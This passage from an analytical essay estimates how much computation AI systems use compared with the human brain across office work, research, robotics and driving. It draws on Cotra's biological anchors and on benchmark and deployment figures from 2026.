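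The results for whole projects are very different. The median project on the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, or 4.1e19 FLOP of brain compute. The Center for AI Safety limited Fable 5's spending to $150 per project. At Anthropic's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, $150 buys 15 million input tokens or 3 million output tokens. Fable 5's size is unknown, so the table uses K3's size and then tries a model ten times larger. The last column multiplies the ratio by the success rate of 15.8% to count the compute used on failed attempts toward the accepted projects.

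| Assumption about the machine | FLOP per project | Compute ratio | Compute ratio with failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens, K3's size | 6e17 | 66 | 10 |
| 15 million tokens, K3's size | 3e18 | 13 | 2 |
| 15 million tokens, ten times K3's size | 3e19 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The machine's advantage of several hundred at human speed shrinks to somewhere between 66 and about one, and might disappear altogether once failures count.

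Several of these assumptions overstate the computation the machine needs. The Center for AI Safety chose the $150 limit to keep too many projects from reaching it, so typical spending was lower. Counting every failure also inflates the estimate, because a manager who learned which jobs a model does badly would stop assigning it those jobs. If Fable 5.2 needs about as many tokens as Fable 5 did, its higher success rate would reduce the penalty for failures from a factor of about six to 2.4. The calculation omits the chips that rendered images and video, but it also omits the freelancers' computers.

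The ratio also depends on the length of the project. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate doesn't fall on projects that took the professional more hours. Since the spending limit was the same for every project, the machine looks best on the longest ones. For a project that took a person 100 hours, the ratios before counting failures would be about nine times those in the table.

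FLOP per finished task determines the cost of using AI for work. It also affects the cost of training when a model learns by attempting whole tasks, because the developer pays for every token of every attempt. But running a model for longer on a task, or running a thousand copies at once, doesn't require more parameters. Cotra's F also sets her parameter count, so it should be compared with the figure for a single copy at human speed, around 1e12 FLOP/s.

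### The jobs Cotra expected to come first

In 2020 Cotra listed kinds of work that models could probably do after training with short horizons. She looked for jobs that divide into short, fairly repetitive pieces with a clear standard of success, and guessed that such models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour. This is how her list compares with late 2026:

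- **Customer service and telemarketing.** Cotra sketched a recipe: train a model on text from the internet, train it further on transcripts of service calls, then improve it with people's ratings of its answers. Developers went on to build general chatbots in much the same way. She also allowed for a human to step in when necessary, so a company can use such a system long before it handles every call.
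- **Personal assistance, such as scheduling, booking and routine email.** Models can now operate ordinary software. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, it scored only 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, so an assistant that runs unsupervised would still make many mistakes.
- **Research assistance, such as editing, finding citations and summarising papers.** Current models do all of these. They have also moved on to harder parts of research.
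- **Programming.** The models Cotra described in 2020 had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days.
- **Repetitive factory work that needs dexterity, such as tying knots, gluing and folding.** This has made the least progress. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for the version before it, but the test takes place in simulation.

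Cotra was right about the four kinds of work done mainly through language, and AI has gone well beyond what she described in programming. She put factory work in the same group because its horizon is short, but AI progress there has been slower, so horizon length alone didn't predict the order in which AI became able to do these jobs. The distinction between old and recent skills predicts that order better, although text was also much easier to collect than recordings of manual work.

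She expected other work to take longer because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does, and training for that might need horizons of months or years. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against such long horizons for office work, since models do no worse on projects that take people longer. But a long project may consist of many short steps, and a freelance brief contains most of what the worker needs to know. Developers also no longer train models only to predict the next token. Kimi K2, for instance, also learned by acting in real and simulated environments.

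Nobody has measured whether her 5% has come true. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar share by combining other researchers' figures. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to language models, and he assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which gives 4.6%. He concluded that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, replied that this was a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing models but ignored tasks that AI could not yet do at all, such as remote work. He expected AI systems to do very badly on any good test of remote work, and warned that extrapolating their scores in a straight line might put success decades or centuries away. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months.

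### Ten bits per second

A different argument for waste starts from how little information people's behaviour carries. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate it at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their simplest example is a fast typist:

1. The typist produces 120 words per minute, or two per second.
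2. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

Other activities have similar rates. One champion studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. The reviewed activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects.

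A whole person transmits about 10 bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit as much. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits per second, about 100 million times as many. Zheng and Meister can explain why the parts of the brain that handle the senses and muscles need so many neurons, but not why the parts that make decisions do.

The number of bits in an answer has little to do with how much computation it takes to find. In chess, a choice among about 30 legal moves carries about five bits, and Deep Blue carried out about 1.4e15 instructions to make it. So even if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and uses 1e14 FLOP per bit, it isn't necessarily wasting nearly everything it computes. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the bit rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. It excludes how hard someone presses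 a key and the thinking that led to the choice of key.

Language models would look wasteful by the same standard. A token has about four characters and so carries about four bits. At 10 tokens per second, K3 would produce about 40 bits per second and use about 5e10 FLOP per bit. This is 2,000 times less than the brain's figure, but counting bits adds nothing to the compute ratio, because the whole difference comes from K3 using about 480 times less computation and producing text four times as fast as the typist.

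Zheng and Meister have better evidence of spare capacity in memory. They estimate that the brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes. A person who absorbed information at a memory champion's pace for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than 1 gigabyte. The brain would therefore have about 10,000 times as much storage as it needs, so it could store information very inefficiently. This estimate assumes that people learn only what they can consciously take in. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds little, because adapting to the general statistics of what the eyes see takes only a few bits. Their argument is less convincing for learning to walk or to recognise thousands of faces.

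They also reject a common explanation for waste, that neurons are so unreliable that the brain needs many copies of each. In monkeys, one neuron can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole animal can, and in people a small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy part of the field of view, so other cells can't take over. They suspect the waste comes from how the brain organises thought. The visual cortex works on thousands of patches of a scene at once, while even a chess grandmaster considers one move at a time. They discuss the possibility that abstract thought reuses circuits that first evolved to steer an animal through its surroundings, and an animal can only go one way at a time. This resembles Moravec's account of the clerk, and it would make the brain a poor design for office work, but it is a hypothesis and doesn't imply a particular value of F.

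### Low runtime compute and large amounts of text

The main objection to using language models to set F is that they are trained on far more text than any person reads. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and at the time she considered it much less useful than a person for almost every language-based job. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. At four bits per token, that is about 2,000 times the most Zheng and Meister think a person could absorb in a century. A network that has seen thousands of examples of a kind of letter may need little computation to write another, because it has less to work out than someone who has seen three.

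Erdil (2024) similarly argues that AI systems would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, since they already use more training data and, by his estimates, at least as much computation. He concludes that the brain must have much better algorithms for some things. He also suggests that much of its advantage may come from its ability to train a very large network on little data. If so, the brain needs some of the computation it seems to waste in office work in order to learn quickly. Larger artificial networks also tend to learn more from each example.

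Models have more data relevant to office work than people do. Counting all sensory input would give people more data overall, because a billion bits per second over 30 years is far more than Kimi K2's training text, but very little of that input is about contracts or spreadsheets.

The measured runtime compute is still correct despite the objection, because a finished model runs on about 1e12 FLOP/s however it learned. The exchange also isn't a bad one for a developer, who pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, while every person has to learn separately. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to make up for worse algorithms by using more computation both in training and at runtime.

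Cotra's formula ties the amount of training data to F, so anyone who puts a language model's F into it without correcting the rest will greatly underestimate training compute. For Kimi K2, dividing 6.4e11 FLOP/s at human speed by her 30 FLOP/s per parameter gives about 2e10 parameters, and the formula then gives about 3e11 tries. If each token counts as one try, K2 trained on 50 times as many. Most of the error comes from the parameter count, because a mixture of experts has many parameters that it doesn't use on every token. With K2's actual total of 1 trillion parameters, the formula gives about 7e12 tries, a bit under half of what it trained on.

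Substituting training data for runtime compute also works only where the data exists. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, but few companies publish records of the meetings, mistakes and private messages behind their decisions. Erdil expects data to be especially scarce for senior management, even though he thinks people are particularly bad at running large organisations and evolution did little to prepare them for it. Developers can pay people to produce examples or have models generate them. Where neither is practical, a model would have to learn the job from about as little experience as a new employee gets, which could take a much larger network than K3.

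## Scientific research and AI research

Modern science is a few centuries old and machine learning a few decades, so by the evolutionary argument the brain should be inefficient at both. But slow learning is a bigger handicap in research than in office work. A model that learns slowly can make up for it in office work by reading thousands of examples, but nobody can give it examples of a discovery that hasn't been made.

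### A crow designed for science

Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that scientific work may waste much of the brain's computing power. He said that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human, although people used to think chess was a hard problem because playing it seems to take all the intelligence a person has. He was fairly sure that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but unsure how much better. He found it "quite conceivable" that a mind about as smart as a crow would beat people badly at science and engineering if it were designed for that work.

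A crow's brain has between one and two billion neurons, or one to two percent of the human number. If each neuron does as much computation as a human one, and the human brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, then a crow's brain does roughly 1e13 to 2e13 FLOP/s. This is about three orders of magnitude below Cotra's F of 1e16, but several times what Kimi K3 uses at human speed.

Christiano described a possibility, and chess only partly supports it. The history of chess programs is good evidence that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. But biology lacks the narrow scope and fixed rules that let chess programs be tiny. On the other hand, a crow uses much of its brain for flying, seeing and finding food, and a machine designed for science could use that same capacity for science alone.

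Erdil made a similar prediction in December 2024. He put abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, at the top of his list of work that AI would take over early. He reasoned that research is new and that the gap between the best researchers and the typical one seems large, though he admitted that his evidence for the gap was anecdotal. The only obstacle he saw was a shortage of good training data, which he expected developers to overcome by paying people to write examples and having models generate more. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs for longer.

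### Learning as an old skill

Research may nevertheless depend on an old ability, the ability to learn efficiently. Cotra asked what a single model would have to do to make the economy grow ten times faster within a few years. It could replace workers across much of the economy, or it could be an "automated scientist/engineer" that speeds up work on some other powerful technology by much more than tenfold. A replacement worker would have to learn new jobs about as quickly as a person does. An automated scientist would have to learn a complex field with very little help, because human researchers could not keep up with it. Either way, the model would need to learn efficiently about things that its training data didn't fully cover.

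Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. SGD applies the same rule whatever the examples are about, whereas a person can reason about what a particular piece of evidence implies. As an illustration, Cotra noted that professional video game players train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000 years' worth of play. She doubted that researchers would write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person, because SGD had been used for decades without becoming much more data-efficient. She expected them to rely on meta-learning, in which SGD trains a model on many learning problems until the model develops a learning process of its own.

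Her argument for long horizons starts from the fact that evolution had already done something similar:

1. Bees, mice, octopuses, crows and dogs can all learn things that their ancestors never encountered, and people spend months teaching dogs to guide the blind or find drugs. Learning well is therefore an old ability.
2. Selection probably worked on it for hundreds of millions of generations, by changing the brain's layout, its motivation and attention, how its connections adjust, and how it develops in childhood.
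3. Over that period, an average generation probably lasted several months or years. An animal that learned slightly better than its rivals gained an advantage over a lifetime, so evolution took about a generation to compare them.
4. A developer may need a similar amount of the model's own time to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. Horizon length measures exactly this, so H could be months or years.

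This claim differs from the one behind her evolution anchor, since she takes only the length of each comparison from evolution and still gets the number of comparisons from the model's parameter count. But the longer horizon greatly increases training compute, because one year is about a million times as long as the 32 seconds in the middle of her short class.

She also sketched two ways such training might work. Developers could put a population of agents into rich simulated worlds where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. Or they could let a model spend subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, on a theorem or a novel and have a person judge the result.

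Step 4 is much weaker than the first two. Evolution selected for learning only through the number of surviving offspring, which took a generation to measure. A developer can test learning directly by giving two models an unfamiliar task and checking which one does better after an hour. Cotra uses a one-hour horizon for this reason in her own estimate for a model that learns video games. She calls generation times a "naive" default, and they are better evidence of how old the skill is than of how long it takes to measure.

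### Why the horizon could be shorter

Cotra gives four reasons why transformative work might not need long horizons:

- **People can judge early steps.** Small children mostly care about approval in the next few minutes, but adults can approve of homework and toothbrushing, which pay off years later. A person who knows which steps lead to good results can reward a model for those steps straight away. If a small model can learn to predict the person's approval, it can then supply the much larger amount of feedback that the main model needs.
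- **Long reasoning consists of short steps.** Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain why in a chain of simple statements about the offer, the company's prospects and so on. Developers could train a model on single steps, have it string many of them together to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching ahead and then learning to predict what the search would choose.
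- **Short tasks can teach general methods.** A model that practises adding numbers of up to some length will probably do best by learning the actual rules of addition, which also work on longer numbers.
- **The long-term part of a skill may be simple.** Suppose that a simulated body is very hard to control, and that it earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move is difficult but gives quick feedback. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps to check, but there is almost nothing to learn.

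For the last case Cotra suggests an average:

Effective horizon = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

N is the amount there is to learn about moving, and M is the amount there is to learn about direction. If N is 10,000 times M, the effective horizon is about two steps. She points out that OpenAI's Dota program became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. But she doubts that anyone can measure what share of a real network goes to each part of a skill, so the formula is only an illustration.

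The second reason has mattered most so far, because developers now train models on chains of reasoning that reached a correct answer.

### What the genome can hold

The size of the genome is a separate reason to think that evolution worked on learning. Erdil observes that the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strength of every synapse. We also share much of it with plants, which have no brain, and the part that differs between people compresses to about 4 megabytes.

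Adults must therefore learn almost everything they know during their lifetimes. In Erdil's view, evolution was a search for good ways to build and train a network, and each lifetime is one training run. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, a run to age 30 takes 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP.

This raises a difficulty for Erdil's prediction that research will be automated early. Learning is old and surely useful, so by his two conditions the brain should be very good at it, including the learning that a researcher does. He still predicts early automation because he thinks more data can make up for a worse algorithm, but Cotra's argument implies that the right data may not exist in research.

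The low training compute of a human life also supports the optimist's case, because it means 1e25 FLOP or less is enough to produce a scientist if the learning algorithm is good enough. Developers already use that much. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3e24 FLOP, in the middle of Erdil's range for a person. K2 is not a scientist, so it must learn much less from the same amount of computation. The genome limits how long a description of the brain's algorithm can be, but a short algorithm can still be very hard to find.

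### Learning an unfamiliar game

In 2020 Cotra wrote that no model had convincingly learned anything that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as a new video game. She attributed this to models being too small and their training horizons too short. Developers have since built models that can learn such things.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goal of small game-like worlds by trying things, without instructions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Counting actions is a fair way to compare how much experience a person and a model need.

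MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI let Astra keep its reasoning from one step to the next but compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. This exaggerates the improvement over those models but doesn't affect the comparison with people. The ARC Prize team also cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. A level is also far shorter than the years a doctoral student takes to learn a field.

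Even so, Astra makes it hard to believe that models need year-long horizons to become quick learners. Under Cotra's formula, training with horizons that long would be unaffordable even for a model of K3's size, so OpenAI must have used shorter ones.

Progress at known games is weaker evidence about this. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But players have published a lot of advice about the game, and a model may have read it.

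### Proofs of open problems

Among areas of research, AI has done best in mathematics. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model brought in ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

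The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was quantum parallel repetition, the problem of how fast the chance of winning falls when players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once and have to win them all. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026), a specialist, describes seeing AI solve this problem after he had spent a couple of years on it as a graduate student. Those years led to some of his proudest work. He had also cared about several of the other problems for a long time.

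Bigger results followed in the autumn. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, according to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. All three proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line.

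Erdil's prediction looks very good here, less than two years after he made it. If theorem proving depends on old brain circuits, as Moravec thought, a machine that had to reproduce those circuits would need a lot of computation, but these models prove theorems in a different way.

But AI may have succeeded early at mathematics for a reason other than evolution. Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them mostly in programming and mathematics. It notes that companies had deliberately worked on both, and that a computer can check the answers automatically. Mathematics is both recent in evolutionary terms and easy to check, so AI's success there fits either explanation.

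Proofs are also a poor test of Cotra's argument about learning, because everything needed to judge a proof is available from the start. A mathematician needs ideas, and the new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that models can produce them, but a proof doesn't require anyone to interpret surprising experimental results. AI research does, and it is as recent as any other skill.

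### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best figures on everyday AI research. It estimates how often coding agents finish, without help, the work that the company's researchers give them. The numbers here come from EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
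|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to October 2026) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. If they gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the real improvement was larger than the rise in the table. Differences in evolutionary age can't explain the gap between 79% and 25%, because both kinds of work are only decades old.

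Researchers at the company find the agents very useful. Rather than lose them, the median researcher would accept a cut of 30% in the team's computing power or 40% in its headcount. But the agents mostly carry out plans that people have made. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, says that agents did little high-level planning and spent much of their effort on coding, evaluations, fixing infrastructure and watching runs. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

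This kind of help can still speed up a whole company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

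### Whole research projects

Two sets of tests at Epoch AI require more independence, and models do much worse on them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a new training technique. The target came from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which human researchers improved a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

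This comparison is demanding because Owen and Bye picked a paper whose idea had worked, and most human researchers who tried to match it from scratch would probably fail too. Owen and Bye also describe their results as early, and the results cover only one technique. Still, agents that could do the whole job of a good researcher should have got further.

The other test uses Epoch's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong's November test included newer models, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard for staff on any task.

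"No task" understates what models can do, because Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, drawing basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If the researchers drop tasks once a model can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain.

The models' failures are more informative than their scores. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, models still tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

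A person who made Astra's mistake would probably notice that something was odd and look into it. Noticing that a result doesn't fit and changing one's beliefs by the right amount is close to what Cotra means by efficient learning, so her argument would lead us to expect these failures. They also fit the other explanation, because a computer can't easily check whether somebody has drawn the right lesson from an experiment, which leaves developers with less to train on. If checking is the problem, better feedback should be enough, and models could stay about the same size. But if people are good at this because evolution spent so long on learning, a model might need a larger network or much more training to match them.

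Some of the most famous proofs came from internal models that the public couldn't use, while Epoch tested publicly available models. This difference may also explain part of the gap between proving the Unique Games Conjecture and failing to plan a project.

### How much computation research takes

None of these results comes with a published FLOP or parameter count. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes Astra as "lightly looped", which presumably means it sends each token through some layers more than once. In that case, counting 2 FLOP per active parameter would underestimate Astra's computation even if OpenAI published its size.

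We can work out how much computation a machine could use before it became less efficient than a brain. Yuen's two years on quantum parallel repetition would be about 4,000 hours of full-time work, in which a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s does 1.4e22 FLOP. A model of K3's size uses about 2e11 FLOP per token, so it would reach that total after 70 billion tokens. For comparison, the reviewers at Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra while trying it out before its launch. Yuen's two years didn't settle the problem, so the human total for a full solution would be higher. OpenAI's model may well have used less computation than the specialists' brains, unless it was far larger than K3 or needed an enormous number of failed attempts.

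EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI per day at list prices, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. K3's size and Fable 5's launch prices, the same stand-ins as for the freelance projects, give a rough idea of the computation involved. For comparison, a brain does about 3e19 FLOP in an eight-hour day.

| Daily agent use | FLOP if all of it is output | FLOP if all of it is input | Machine's FLOP divided by the brain's |
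|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (median) | 1e19 | 5e19 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| $23,000 (90th percentile) | 1e20 | 5e20 | 3 to 17 |

The typical researcher's agents therefore do about as much computation in a day as the researcher's brain does, and the heaviest users' agents do several times more. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because OpenAI's prices and model sizes are different. They also leave out the experiments, which human researchers have to run too. They don't give a compute ratio, because nobody knows how much of the research the agents did.

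The figure is much lower for one copy at human speed, which is the fair comparison with Cotra's F. The median researcher's $2,400, if spent entirely on output, would buy 48 million tokens, enough to keep about 170 copies writing at 10 tokens per second for an eight-hour day. One copy of a model ten times the size of K3 would run on 2e13 FLOP/s, about as much as a crow's brain. OpenAI's internal model would have to be nearly 500 times the size of K3 to need as much as a human brain. So for proving theorems, Christiano's guess was probably about right, and an F of 1e13 is easier to defend than 1e16. No machine yet runs a research project from start to finish well enough to allow a comparison.

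## Physical work: handling objects, moving and driving

Moving a body and handling objects are among the tasks the brain is most likely to do efficiently. Both meet Erdil's two conditions, so a robot might need close to the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s to match a person at them.

Nobody knows how much of the brain physical work uses. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has about four fifths of the brain's neurons. Most of them are tiny cells with few synapses, so the cerebellum's share of the brain's computation could be much smaller. The comparisons here use a compute figure for the whole brain.

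### How much computation robots use

Many of the most capable robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables, and it can control several kinds of robot. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters process the images and the instruction, and another 860 million, called the "action expert", generate the movements.

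Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands per second, but the model runs only two or three times per second. Each run plans 50 commands, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the next plan takes over. A rough estimate of the runtime compute goes like this:

1. The robot has up to four cameras. At a few hundred tokens per image, one run processes about 1,000 tokens.
2. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the 4 billion parameters use 8e12 FLOP.
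3. The action expert makes five passes over 50 tokens, which adds about 4e11 FLOP.
4. Two or three runs per second come to about 2e13 FLOP/s.

The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out earlier camera frames and some of the image processing. But it can't be above about 4e14. The model runs on one H100, a data-centre chip that does about 1e15 FLOP/s, and each run takes 38 to 127 milliseconds.

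π0.7 often works better with help from a second model, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. The generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the robot tries to make the real scene match. A new set of pictures takes four more H100s 1.25 seconds to produce, and the robot gets one at least every four seconds. Each set requires 25 passes over nearly 10,000 tokens, with about 7 billion parameters working on each token. That comes to roughly 3.5e15 FLOP per set, or 9e14 FLOP/s.

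NVIDIA's DreamZero, which generates video of what is about to happen and derives the robot's movements from it, may use even more. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that DreamZero needs two GB200 GPUs to run about seven times per second. At about 2.5e15 FLOP/s each, those GPUs could do five times as much computation as the brain. DreamZero can probably manage with less, because Chiam and colleagues found that one B300 GPU running a streamlined version could generate movements for seven robots, though they didn't check whether the robots would still perform as well.

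| System | Parameters used | Runtime compute (FLOP/s) | Brain's 1e15 FLOP/s divided by the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, at 10 tokens per second | 1.04e11 | 2e12 | about 480 |
| π0.7 alone | 5e9 | 2e13 to 4e14 | 2.5 to 50 |
| π0.7 with the image generator | 1.9e10 | about 1e15 | about 1 |
| DreamZero on two GB200s | 1.4e10 | up to 5e15 | 0.2 or more |

π0.7 has a twentieth of K3's active parameters but uses at least ten times as much computation. A language model at human speed handles ten tokens per second, while a robot has to process several images, each worth hundreds of tokens, several times per second. Most of π0.7's computation goes into interpreting what it sees, and only about 5% into working out how to move. This fits Moravec's point that the flood of data from the eyes makes sensing expensive.

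It also breaks the relation that Cotra's formula assumes between F and the number of parameters. She assumed about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, while π0.7 uses at least 4,000. At her ratio, a model with π0.7's runtime compute would have about 7e11 parameters, over 100 times as many as π0.7 has, and the formula would then overestimate the number of training tries by a factor of about 50. So even if physical work requires as much runtime compute as the brain uses, training for it could take much less compute than Cotra's formula implies.

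Robot models also use little training compute. Epoch AI puts Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 at 6.1e22 FLOP, Figure's Helix at 8.8e22 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 at 5.8e23, all from the first half of 2025. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released that July, used 5e26, about 900 to 8,000 times as much. If a child's brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, it does about 1.6e23 FLOP by the age of five, more than twice the total for π0.5.

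### What robots can do

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence on robots that work without human control. Many of the results come from companies' own demonstrations.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse (Amazon's Vulcan) | Over 99% for deployments of this kind | Nearly equal | Fixed arm in an area without people; asks for help with difficult items |
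| Folding napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | 60% | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with no human help |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | 95% | About a quarter | One-hour unedited video; no test on new types of package |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About a fifth for simple items | Falls to 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | About a fifth | No test on other shoes |
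| A set of household challenges, including using a key (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% on average | About a fifth for the key | Under nine hours of training data for most tasks |

Robots do best when the objects are similar and the owner can arrange the workplace around the machine. Homes meet neither condition, and Rivière and Denain found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen after a meal. The closest thing to a furniture-building robot could position one type of plank while a person drove the screws.

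π0.7, which came out two months later, handles unfamiliar work better than earlier models. Its success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

In one test of a new combination of robot and task, Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 directly with people. The task was to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that π0.7 had never used for laundry. Ten expert operators tried it by remote control, without practice. They averaged 375 hours of experience with the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 80% for π0.7. Each operator made only three attempts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

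π0.7 used the image generator in this test, so its runtime compute was about 1e15 FLOP/s. The compute ratio is therefore about one, or between 0.01 and 100 across Carlsmith's range for the brain. This is far below the ratios for chess or language, as the evolutionary argument would predict. But steering unfamiliar arms by remote control is a recent skill, and people fold shirts much better with their own hands. A robot that matched them at that might need more computation than π0.7 uses, or just better software and hands.

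### Driverless cars

Driving is also recent, but it relies on old abilities such as judging distance and predicting where moving things will go. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five parts of the United States. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

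The company adjusted the human figures to make the comparison fair. It counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, gave more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most, and allowed for minor injuries that people don't report to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

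Driving requires fast vision in a crowded and changing scene, and self-driving cars do this well enough to be much safer than the average driver. Their lower crash rate doesn't prove that they see as well as people do, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a machine could beat that average by paying attention all the time.

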